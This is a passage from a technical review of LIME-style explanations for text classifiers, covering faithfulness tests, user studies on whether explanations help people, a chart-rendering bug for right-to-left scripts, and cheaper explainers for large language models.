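where each sentence's weights count in absolute value and are divided by the sentence's length. (The published formula leaves negative weights negative, which would make them cancel positive ones.) Suppose the positive sentence has a total of 0.6 in positive weights and 0.1 in negative ones, and the negative sentence has 0.1 and 0.4. The score is then (0.6 + 0.4) / 1.2, or 0.83. Random weights score about 0.5.

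The researchers tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers. Only two did clearly better than chance.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Tweets expressing six emotions | 0.85 | 0.94 |

This test measures whether a method finds the right sentence, but not whether it finds the right word within that sentence. A method that spread its weight evenly over the words of the positive sentence would score as well as one that picked out "superb". A positive review can also contain real criticism, in which case a faithful explanation loses points for identifying it. Mosaics are also unusual texts, although every sentence in them is intact.

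### Deletion tests

The most common tests need no known answer. They remove the words an explanation ranks highest and measure how the classifier's score changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two such measures from a benchmark called ERASER. If R is the set of top-ranked words, they are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

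A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the classifier's score falls a lot when the words identified as important are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the score falls little when only those words are kept.

With a deletion curve, there is no need to choose how many words to delete. The program deletes the words one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and plots the classifier's score after each deletion. A smaller area under the curve means that deleting the words in the explanation's order lowered the score sooner. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "superb acting, clever plot" a score of 0.95 for "positive". Explanation A ranks the words in the order "superb", "clever", "acting", "plot", and explanation B ranks them "acting", "superb", "plot", "clever".

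| Words deleted | Score, explanation A | Score, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.61 for A and 0.80 for B. With two words in R, comprehensiveness is 0.50 for A and 0.17 for B. If "superb clever" scores 0.93 and "acting superb" scores 0.82, sufficiency is 0.02 for A and 0.13 for B, so A does better on all three measures.

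Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. If a classifier scores a review 1 when it contains "great" or "superb" and 0 when it contains neither, then for a review with both words, an explanation that ranks "great" first has perfect sufficiency for one word, because "great" alone keeps the score at 1. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the score stays at 1 when "great" is removed and "superb" remains.

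Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used a version that measures performance over a whole dataset. They masked from 0% to 100% of each text's words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and calculated the area under the curve of lost performance. In this version, a larger area indicates a more faithful explanation.

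Miok and colleagues used a deletion curve to test their focused LIME, which varies only key phrases and clinical terms in hospital discharge notes. On 20 correctly classified notes of patients who stayed longer than the median, the average area under the curve was 0.668 for focused LIME and 0.742 for ordinary LIME. They take the lower area as evidence that the focused explanations are more faithful.

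The evidence is weak because the test used only 20 notes and the researchers don't report how much the areas varied. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2 across notes, the average difference of 0.074 would have a standard error of about 0.045, so chance could plausibly explain it. The researchers also don't report a curve for words deleted in random order, which would show how much of the fall comes simply from losing text.

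Even if the difference is real, it may not mean that the classifier relies on clinical terms. A long note has hundreds of distinct words, most with tiny effects, so sampling noise can push irrelevant words to the top of ordinary LIME's list. Restricting the candidates reduces this problem. Drawing more variants might have reduced it too, without excluding any words in advance.

### Why deletion tests are partly circular

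LIME chooses its weights to predict how deleting words changes the classifier's score, so a deletion test favours LIME and other explainers that delete words. A program that searched directly for the deletion order that lowers the score fastest would have the best possible curve, even if it described the classifier's behaviour on ordinary sentences poorly.

Explainers that replace words measure the effect of replacing a word rather than deleting it, so a deletion test can count their correct explanations as mistakes. In Cai and colleagues' example "horrible food", a deletion test would probably rate "horrible" as unimportant, although replacing it with "great" reverses the label.

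The test also relies on the same kind of unnatural text as the explainer, so it cannot reveal errors that such text causes in the explanation. For the hypothetical classifier that fails on texts without a verb, LIME gives "was" a large weight, and deleting "was" reverses the label. Comprehensiveness is therefore high, and the explanation passes the test even though it is wrong for every sentence the classifier will receive in use.

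Mariotti and colleagues describe a variation in which a language model fills the gaps. It works only when at most about 20% of the tokens are missing, because such models learned to fill gaps in mostly complete texts.

Despite this circularity, deletion-based explainers sometimes lose deletion tests. In the masking test of Atanasova and colleagues, gradient methods, which remove no words, did best, and LIME did worse. Because such tests are biased in favour of deletion-based explainers, a loss is strong evidence against one, but a win needs support from another kind of test.

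### Edits that keep the meaning

One such test changes the wording but not the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used it to check whether classifiers rely on superficial patterns in their training data. In the main task, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds that the label is "contradicts" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs, but this does not prove that a classifier trained on the data uses the word.

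To test whether the classifier relied on a pattern, the researchers had one language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern then fell significantly, they concluded that it had relied on the pattern.

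BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on only six. One pattern that multiplied the odds of the label "contradicts" by ten in the data affected neither classifier. Before researchers use even a strong pattern in the data as the known answer for testing an explanation, they therefore have to check that the classifier uses it, as Bastings and colleagues did with their planted tokens.

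The same procedure could test a surrogate. If LIME gives "never" a large weight for "contradicts", rewriting the sentence without "never" should lower the probability of that label. On film reviews, however, Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on any of the sentiment words they tested. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the complaint in other words, so the score should stay about the same even if the classifier depends heavily on "terrible" in the original review. This test detects reliance on a particular wording, while deletion also detects reliance on what the words mean.

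The edits are imperfect as well. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Agreement with human rationales

Many comparisons score explanations against human rationales. Atanasova and colleagues used average precision. For each word the annotators marked, this metric computes the share of marked words among all words the explanation ranks at least as high, then averages these shares. The score is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

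Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators marked measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Suppose a negative review says "I dozed off", annotators mark "dozed" and "off", and the classifier has learned to rely on an actor's name. A faithful explanation ranks the actor's first name and surname at the top and the marked words third and fourth. Its average precision is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.42. An unfaithful explanation that puts "dozed" and "off" first scores 1. The test therefore gives the faithful explanation a lower score when the classifier relies on the wrong words, which is when a developer most needs a faithful explanation.

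Rationales are better evidence when there is independent reason to think the classifier uses the same words as people. High accuracy is not enough, because a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Atanasova and colleagues found that networks with high scores on the masking test did not necessarily agree closely with people, and they treat the two as separate properties. Agreement may still be useful, because they expect explanations that resemble human reasons to be easier for users to follow.

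### Comparing LIME with other methods

Different methods can contradict each other on a single word. For one film-review sentence, Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier was responding to famous names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

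Atanasova and colleagues made one of the broadest early comparisons, covering three tasks and three kinds of network. Besides the masking test and agreement with rationales, they measured how well the explanations predicted the classifier's confidence. They also checked whether similar internal activity was accompanied by similar explanations, both across texts and across networks trained from different random starting points. The table shows the average of all five measures for BERT, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

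| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The researchers conclude that gradient methods are best overall, followed by LIME. But the average combines faithfulness with plausibility and other properties. On film reviews, random scores beat Shapley value sampling, which suggests that the average is a poor guide to faithfulness there. LIME did well at predicting confidence, as expected of a method fitted to the classifier's scores.

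LIME did better in later tests with known answers. It found planted tokens in BERT more reliably than Integrated Gradients did, and it was better at separating planted names from random ones in GPT-2. The two methods performed about equally on mosaics. *LIME-LLM* reports that its method beat LIME by wide margins, but it judged explanations against human rationales, so the result does not show that LIME's explanations were less faithful.

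A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Bastings and colleagues planted a single token in film-review sentences and tried to find it using BERT's gradients. Precision was 0.99 when they took the norm of the gradients and about 0.4 when they took the mean. When they planted an ordered pair of tokens instead, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.71 with a blank input of mask tokens and 0.14 with one of padding tokens, which normally fill out short texts. A published ranking of methods therefore applies to the settings and kind of network tested. A developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut can plant one like it in a copy of the training data, retrain the classifier, and see which method finds it.

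## What people can do with these explanations

Researchers have asked people to use surrogate explanations to choose between classifiers, repair a classifier, predict its output and decide whether to follow its advice. The explanations helped people find and remove an obvious flaw. On text, they rarely helped people predict what a classifier would do, and they sometimes made wrong predictions more convincing.

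### Choosing the better classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues set up a case in which the classifier with the higher test accuracy was the wrong one to choose. They trained one support vector machine on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and another on the same posts with many of the words that are informative only in that collection removed. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects.

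| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side. Each explanation showed at most six words. The participants then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

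There were 100 workers in each of four settings, which combined two explanation methods with two ways of choosing posts. Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four settings. They did better with LIME than with greedy word removal, and better when an algorithm called submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Submodular pick favours posts whose explanations contain important words the user has not yet seen. If "Posting" and "Host" explain the predictions for two posts, it shows only one of those posts and replaces the other with a post explained by different words.

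No group made the choice without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study of the same newsgroup collection, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes and still did not notice the serious problems in the data.

### Why "Posting" and "Host" gave the flaw away

Anyone who knows what the classifier is for can see that header words such as "Posting" and "Host" are irrelevant. Relying on them raised the test accuracy because the test posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts, but it didn't help on web pages, which don't have such headers.

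Users could spot this just by seeing "Posting" near the top of the list, whether its weight was 0.1 or 0.3. Sampling noise and the choice of bandwidth therefore matter much less for this task than for others. But the method works only if the user already knows which words are irrelevant.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, then asked 27 graduate students whether they trusted it. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from having a second look.

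Developers still use these explanations to find flaws in classifiers. *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) describes a fake-news classifier for which SHAP highlighted tokens that made no sense as evidence. The researchers concluded that the classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset.

### Repairing the classifier

In a second experiment on the newsgroup posts, ten workers each saw explanations of ten of the original classifier's predictions, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. For each worker, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the marked words and retrained the classifier, producing ten new classifiers. Five workers then examined each of these, which led to 50 classifiers, and a third round led to 250.

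Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. It rose more when submodular pick chose the posts. Each worker spent 3.6 minutes on a round, so a path through all three rounds took about 11 minutes. With submodular pick, a path removed 200 words on average, of which 174 were each selected by at least half of the workers.

This experiment also lacked a comparison group. The workers judged words by their meaning alone, so they might have improved the classifier just as much by going through a list of its most frequent words. Such a comparison would have shown how much LIME's weights contributed.

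### Predicting the classifier's output

Predicting what a classifier will do with a new text requires more than recognising an irrelevant word. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that people could not pass without predicting the classifier's behaviour. They gave no explanations for the test texts, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. They also made sure that the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so people could not succeed by giving the correct label.

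The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they predicted how the classifier would label an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

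LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on records of people's income, but by only 0.99 points on sentences from film reviews, from an average of about 63%. The 95% confidence interval for the film review result runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the study doesn't rule out either a useful gain or a harmful effect. None of the four other methods had a clear effect on text either.

In one of the failures, the classifier labelled the original sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04 in magnitude, and a constant of 0.91, which implies that the label would stay positive even if all five were deleted. The classifier labelled the edited sentence, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME had fitted its surrogate to copies of the original sentence with words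 deleted, so the explanation contained no information about the new word "devoid".

Some newer tests lack these precautions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a classifier's output while looking at an explanation of that same output. The classifiers were also right on 80% to 90% of the test texts, so participants could do well by giving each text's correct label.

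### Editing a text to change the prediction

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 online workers, about 25 per group, experiment with a classifier. One of the classifiers was a BERT model that detects fake hotel reviews with 89.8% accuracy, while people manage about 60%. Participants guessed the classifier's label for a review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described, seeing the new score after each edit. They saw explanations for the 20 training reviews but not for the 10 test reviews.

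| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews with changed label | Fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights of a global linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights plus word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

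No explanation clearly improved the guesses. On the editing task, participants scored lower with LIME than without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. LIME didn't help during training either, when participants could see its highlights as they edited. They did pay attention to the highlights, as 67% of their first substitutions changed a word that LIME ranked in the top fifth. But those edits lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the linear model.

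The linear model is also a surrogate, but a global one. Arora and colleagues trained it on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT's label on 88.2% of them. The lists contained its 20 strongest words for each class, and participants could apply them to any review and insert words from them. LIME's weights describe one review and its variants, so to use LIME on a new review, participants would have had to work out a general pattern from 20 separate explanations.

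Unlike the workers in the newsgroup experiments, participants in this task also couldn't use a highlighted word's meaning to judge whether it was suspicious, because most people don't know which words distinguish fake reviews from genuine ones.

### A case in which LIME did harm

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) studied another task with unfamiliar cues. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a document as written by a person or a machine. Each participant made predictions before and after studying one method's explanations of other documents.

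| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |

LIME lowered participants' accuracy by almost ten points, yet they rated it the most useful of the three methods. SHAP and anchors had no clear effect on accuracy. The significance test for LIME treats each participant's answers as independent, so its p-value is somewhat too low.

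The explanations themselves may have been poor. To match SHAP's running time, the researchers gave LIME only 500 or 1,000 variants per document, and repeated runs agreed only slightly better than chance. In documents assembled from human and machine sentences, LIME's top word came from a sentence of the predicted class 55% of the time, no better than random scores. LIME did about as well as SHAP in a deletion test, but such tests favour LIME. Schoenegger and colleagues also suspect that explanation length mattered, because LIME displayed ten words while SHAP scored every word.

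### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models to predict the classifier's output instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this approach with several kinds of explanation, including LIME. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

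Adding LIME's explanations usually improved the scores only slightly. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly classify the texts on their own and make little use of the explanations. A small gain could mean that an explanation is uninformative or that the model didn't use it, so this kind of test is a poor substitute for a study with people.

### Trusting a wrong prediction

People often see explanations when they are deciding whether to follow a classifier's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had about 100 online workers per condition judge whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The RoBERTa classifier was right on 84% of the reviews, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw its prediction and confidence, and others also saw the words LIME identified as evidence for the prediction.

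On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. The highlights made no significant difference to average accuracy on beer or book reviews. On beer reviews, however, they improved people's decisions when the classifier was right and worsened them when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

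A perfectly faithful explanation can lead people to miss a classifier's mistake. If a review praises a beer's aroma but ends by calling the beer undrinkable, and the classifier wrongly labels the review positive, a faithful explanation highlights the praise. Bansal and colleagues point out that a participant could easily stop reading there and miss the negative ending.

With book reviews, however, highlights helped people reject wrong advice. People working alone could correctly judge most of the book reviews that the classifier got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the classifier less. Participants also saw the correct answer after every review, which users normally don't, so over-trust may be harder to correct in practice.

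Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both classes whenever the classifier's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain predictions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Having one of the researchers choose the highlights instead of LIME made no significant difference either, so better word selection alone may not solve the problem.

Asking users whether an explanation is good does not reveal over-trust. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the classifier's output better after seeing explanations they rated highly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites work in which explanations without real content satisfied users as much as ones they could act on.

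Studies that only collect ratings are difficult to interpret. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a fake-review classifier. One highlighted words using a method that passes the classifier's score back through its layers. The other was a text written by a language model, with prompts based on interviews about how people judge reviews. Participants rated the texts as easier to understand, more trustworthy and more persuasive. But an explanation built around people's own criteria is likely to sound convincing whether or not the classifier uses those criteria, so the ratings don't show that anyone understood the classifier better.

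### Labels that nobody can read

Even a correct explanation is useless if the user cannot read the words next to the weights. LIME's bar charts and SHAP's plots use Matplotlib, a general plotting library, to draw their labels. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* reports that Matplotlib versions up to 3.10.8 draw the letters of right-to-left languages in the wrong order and, in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, fail to join them.

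To measure the damage, the researchers drew 200 words per language and had a text-recognition program read them back. The table shows the number of character errors divided by word length, so 0 is perfect and about 1 means the word is lost. In the workaround, which is a common fix, the user's program joins and reorders the letters before Matplotlib draws them.

| Language | 3.10.8, default | 3.10.8, workaround | 3.11.0, default | 3.11.0, workaround |
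|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, orders and joins the letters itself. It therefore reorders text that the workaround has already reordered, and readable labels become unreadable without any error message. The workaround never worked for Urdu, because the font used for its Nastaliq script lacks the characters that the workaround substitutes. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu in the default output of 3.11.0 are mostly due to the limits of the recognition program.

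The researchers' own software draws each label as an image in a suitable font, but screen readers cannot read these images, and the charts still run from left to right. The software gives the same results with both versions. The researchers have not yet tested whether native speakers understand the corrected charts better.

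## When the classifier is a large language model

A large language model can classify texts without training on labelled examples. The user gives it instructions, such as "Label this message urgent or not urgent", and the message, and it writes a label. The classifier f is the probability that the model writes a given label when it receives the instructions and the text. The explanation program varies the text but keeps the instructions the same. Rewording the instructions creates a new classifier, so the surrogate's weights hold only for the instructions used.

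Every variant requires a call to a model far larger than BERT. The texts are often long, and some services return a label without a probability. The model can also respond to a fragment with a reply such as "I need more context", so the program needs a rule for answers that match none of the labels.

### What a neighbourhood costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of explaining one label for a 1,000-token text, not counting the instructions.

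| Variants | Text input | Total with a 5-token label | Total with 500 tokens of reasoning and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $40.00 | $41.00 | $140.00 |
| 200 | $1.60 | $1.64 | $5.60 |
| 20 | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.56 |

These figures are for variants that are all as long as the original. LIME deletes about half the text on average, which would roughly halve the input cost.

Long instructions can cost more than the text. A labelling guide of 5,000 tokens, sent 5,000 times, adds $200. Because the guide never changes, the program can put it first and have the service store it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes. Reading it back costs $0.20 per million tokens with this model, so the $200 falls to about $5. Anthropic also halves the price of input and output for requests that can wait for batch processing.

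An auditor examining one disputed decision can afford $41 for 5,000 variants. Explaining 1,000 decisions a day would cost $41,000 a day with that many variants each, or about $164 with 20 each. But a text of 1,000 tokens has several hundred distinct words, and even 200 variants can't determine a separate weight for each word. A program with a small budget has to reduce the number of features or get its scores from a cheaper source.

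### From sentences to words

One way to reduce the number of features is to treat whole sentences as units and split only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, MExGen. It is designed for summaries and answers to questions, but it also works for labels.

1. The program deletes one sentence at a time and records how far the score of the original output falls.
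2. It rescales these drops so that the smallest becomes −1 and the largest +1. It selects at most k sentences, and can also require a rescaled score above a threshold.
3. It splits the selected sentences into words or short phrases and leaves the others whole.
4. It makes about five variants per unit, deleting at most two units at a time, and fits a linear surrogate without a penalty.

Suppose four sentences have drops of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.40. The rescaled scores are −1, −0.82, 1 and 0.27. With k = 3 and a threshold of 1/3, the program splits only the third sentence.

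The savings are large for long texts. If a 1,000-token text has 40 sentences, the first step takes 40 calls. Splitting three sentences into four phrases each leaves 49 units, which need about 245 more calls. These 285 calls cost about $2.30 at the prices above. Using five variants for each of the text's 750 words would take 3,750 calls and cost about $31.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their surrogate C-LIME, but it is unrelated to the C-LIME that adds noise to embeddings. On a small summarisation model, their C-LIME ranked units better than ordinary LIME did with the same units and number of calls. To measure this, they deleted up to 20% of the tokens and plotted the fall in the score, so a larger area under the deletion curve means a better ranking. The table compares their C-LIME with deleting one unit at a time and with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups tokens into spans.

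| Task and model | C-LIME | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, Llama-3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a passage, Llama-3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

C-LIME barely improves on deleting one unit at a time, which needs no surrogate. The choice of units seems to matter more than the fit of the surrogate. The comparison uses a deletion test, and such tests favour methods that work by deleting units.

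Refinement can miss important words. If a sentence contains one phrase that strongly supports the label and another that opposes it just as strongly, deleting the whole sentence may have no effect, in which case the program never splits it. The program also selects only the highest scores, so strong evidence against the label stays at sentence level. And if four sentences repeat the same decisive fact, deleting two of them may have no effect.

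### Surrogates that include interactions

Coarser units don't help a linear surrogate represent interactions between words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", linear methods give "never" and "fails" positive weights, which doesn't show that the two words are positive only as a pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate with terms for combinations of words, without listing every possible combination.

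SPEX uses a Fourier expansion, in which each word counts as +1 if the variant keeps it and −1 if not. For the two-word example, the expansion is

score = 0.475 + 0.175 · not + 0.025 · bad + 0.225 · not · bad

This reproduces all four scores exactly. The single-word coefficients are half the weights of the ordinary linear fit (+0.35 and +0.05), and the pair's coefficient is the largest.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ such coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It chooses its masks so that the scores yield sums of many coefficients. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, changing the masks systematically flips the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy transmissions, so SPEX can still identify the words when the scores contain moderate errors.

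Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per text. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the scores up to about 20% better than linear methods. Only the two question-answering tasks used a large language model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while the sentiment task used DistilBERT. The score in the question-answering tasks was based on the probability of the model's original answer.

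They also examined a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. A trolley is rolling away from five people, and the model has to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a negative joint effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people. Replacing "trolley" with "cart" would be a simple way to test this.

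The number of calls is a serious obstacle. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features, which would cost about $160 for the 1,000-token text. Their own method needs about a tenth as many. It relies on their finding, in two tasks, that when several features have a large joint effect, smaller groups of those features usually do too. On average, for more than 80% of the large joint effects, the effects of the groups with one feature fewer were also among the largest.

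1. ProxySPEX draws α · n · log₂ n random masks, with α between 2 and 8 in the experiments, and runs the model on them.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.
3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fidelity of the trees.
4. It may fit these coefficients again to the original scores.

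On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the scores 15% to 25% better than the lasso. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. The sentiment classifier was again DistilBERT, but the two question-answering tasks used Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

For 40 sentences, the formula gives about 430 to 1,700 calls, or $3.50 to $14. For a review of 512 words, it gives at least 9,200 calls, more than LIME's default. The method is therefore affordable for a commercial model only with coarse units, such as sentences. Like a single decision tree, it can also miss two words that have a large effect together but none separately.

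Both methods sample all masks with equal probability, so the average variant lacks half its words. Their fidelity scores therefore reflect how the model responds to heavily damaged text and are weak evidence of how it responds to small edits. Users must also interpret up to 200 terms, and Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

### A smaller model as a stand-in

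Another way to save money is to call the expensive model only once. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) records a closed model's answer and has a smaller open model score the variants. The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the closed model and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters as the open one.

For each variant, the open model calculates the probability of the recorded answer, and the program measures how much this differs from the result for the intact text. The proximity weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original and σ is the median distance. The distance is computed by matching the token vectors of the two texts, taking the tokens' positions into account. The program then fits a linear surrogate and divides the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of the absolute values. This discards the signs, so a word that supports the label and one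 that opposes it can get the same score.

Picov and Goru compared their method, RoPE-LIME, with gSMILE, which calls the closed model for every variant. They marked the five most influential words in each of 50 questions and measured how well each method ranked them, using 60 variants. The ROC-AUC was 0.563 for RoPE-LIME, only slightly better than chance (0.5), and 0.431 for gSMILE. They attribute part of gSMILE's low score to its use of newly generated text, which can change a lot after a small edit.

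A second test used questions with several supporting sentences. For texts of six to eight sentences, RoPE-LIME's sampling method scored 0.641, compared with 0.447 for deleting one sentence at a time. However, Picov and Goru selected the best of many settings on the same examples, and the sampling method appears to have used more variants. Picov and Goru describe its complexity as logarithmic, but in their best settings the number of variants grows slightly faster than the number of sentences. With natural logarithms, their formula gives about 19 variants for eight sentences, compared with eight for deleting one at a time.

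Neither test shows that the explanation describes GPT-4o mini. Every score in the fit comes from Qwen, so the weights describe how Qwen rates GPT-4o mini's answer. If GPT-4o mini labels a complaint "urgent" because it mentions a lawyer, but Qwen responds to the word "today", RoPE-LIME would highlight "today". Human labels can't reveal this mistake, because a person might also consider "today" a good reason.

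The program can check the open model directly by running both models on 50 variants and comparing their scores, which costs about $0.41 for a 1,000-token text. The open model is a reasonable substitute on this text if the scores rise and fall together; otherwise, the weights explain only the open model.

### Learning to predict the explanation

In *PFLex* (2025), Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva train a network to predict LIME's weights, which avoids making variants of each new text. They first run LIME on about 1,000 sentences per class to get weights for training. The network takes BERT's vectors for a word and for the whole text, reduces each to 64 numbers, and returns their cosine similarity as the word's importance.

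For a word with LIME weight w and predicted similarity s, the training loss is −w·s + s². The loss is smallest when s = w/2, so the network learns to return half the LIME weight. It therefore learns LIME's errors too, which Rahulamathavan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

PFLex took 0.55 seconds to explain a 30-word sentence, compared with 40.77 seconds for LIME, and needed about 4,000 times less computation. The two methods' scores were only about 60% similar over all words, but more than 90% similar for the top tenth, or about three words per sentence. Deleting PFLex's top-ranked word lowered an emotion classifier's accuracy from 93% to 34.2%, while deleting LIME's lowered it to 19.8%, so LIME was better at finding the decisive word.

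The savings begin only after training. If the researchers used LIME's default of 5,000 variants, the 6,000 training sentences for the emotion classifier required 30 million classifier runs. That is feasible for BERT but very expensive for a commercial language model. The network would also need new training data whenever the instructions changed. PFLex needs the classifier's hidden vectors too, which closed services normally don't provide. *PLEX* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a similar approach for large language models that also uses the model's hidden vectors.

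### Explaining by comparison with typical sentences

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, a method that trains one surrogate for a whole collection of texts. It splits each text into sentences and compares each sentence with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype is a vector, and the nearest training sentence shows the user what it represents.

In their example, a hotel review has three sentences. The first, which praises the clean room, has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence contributes 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87. The sentences about the staff and the breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45. The total is 2.02 for "positive", compared with 0.45 for "negative".

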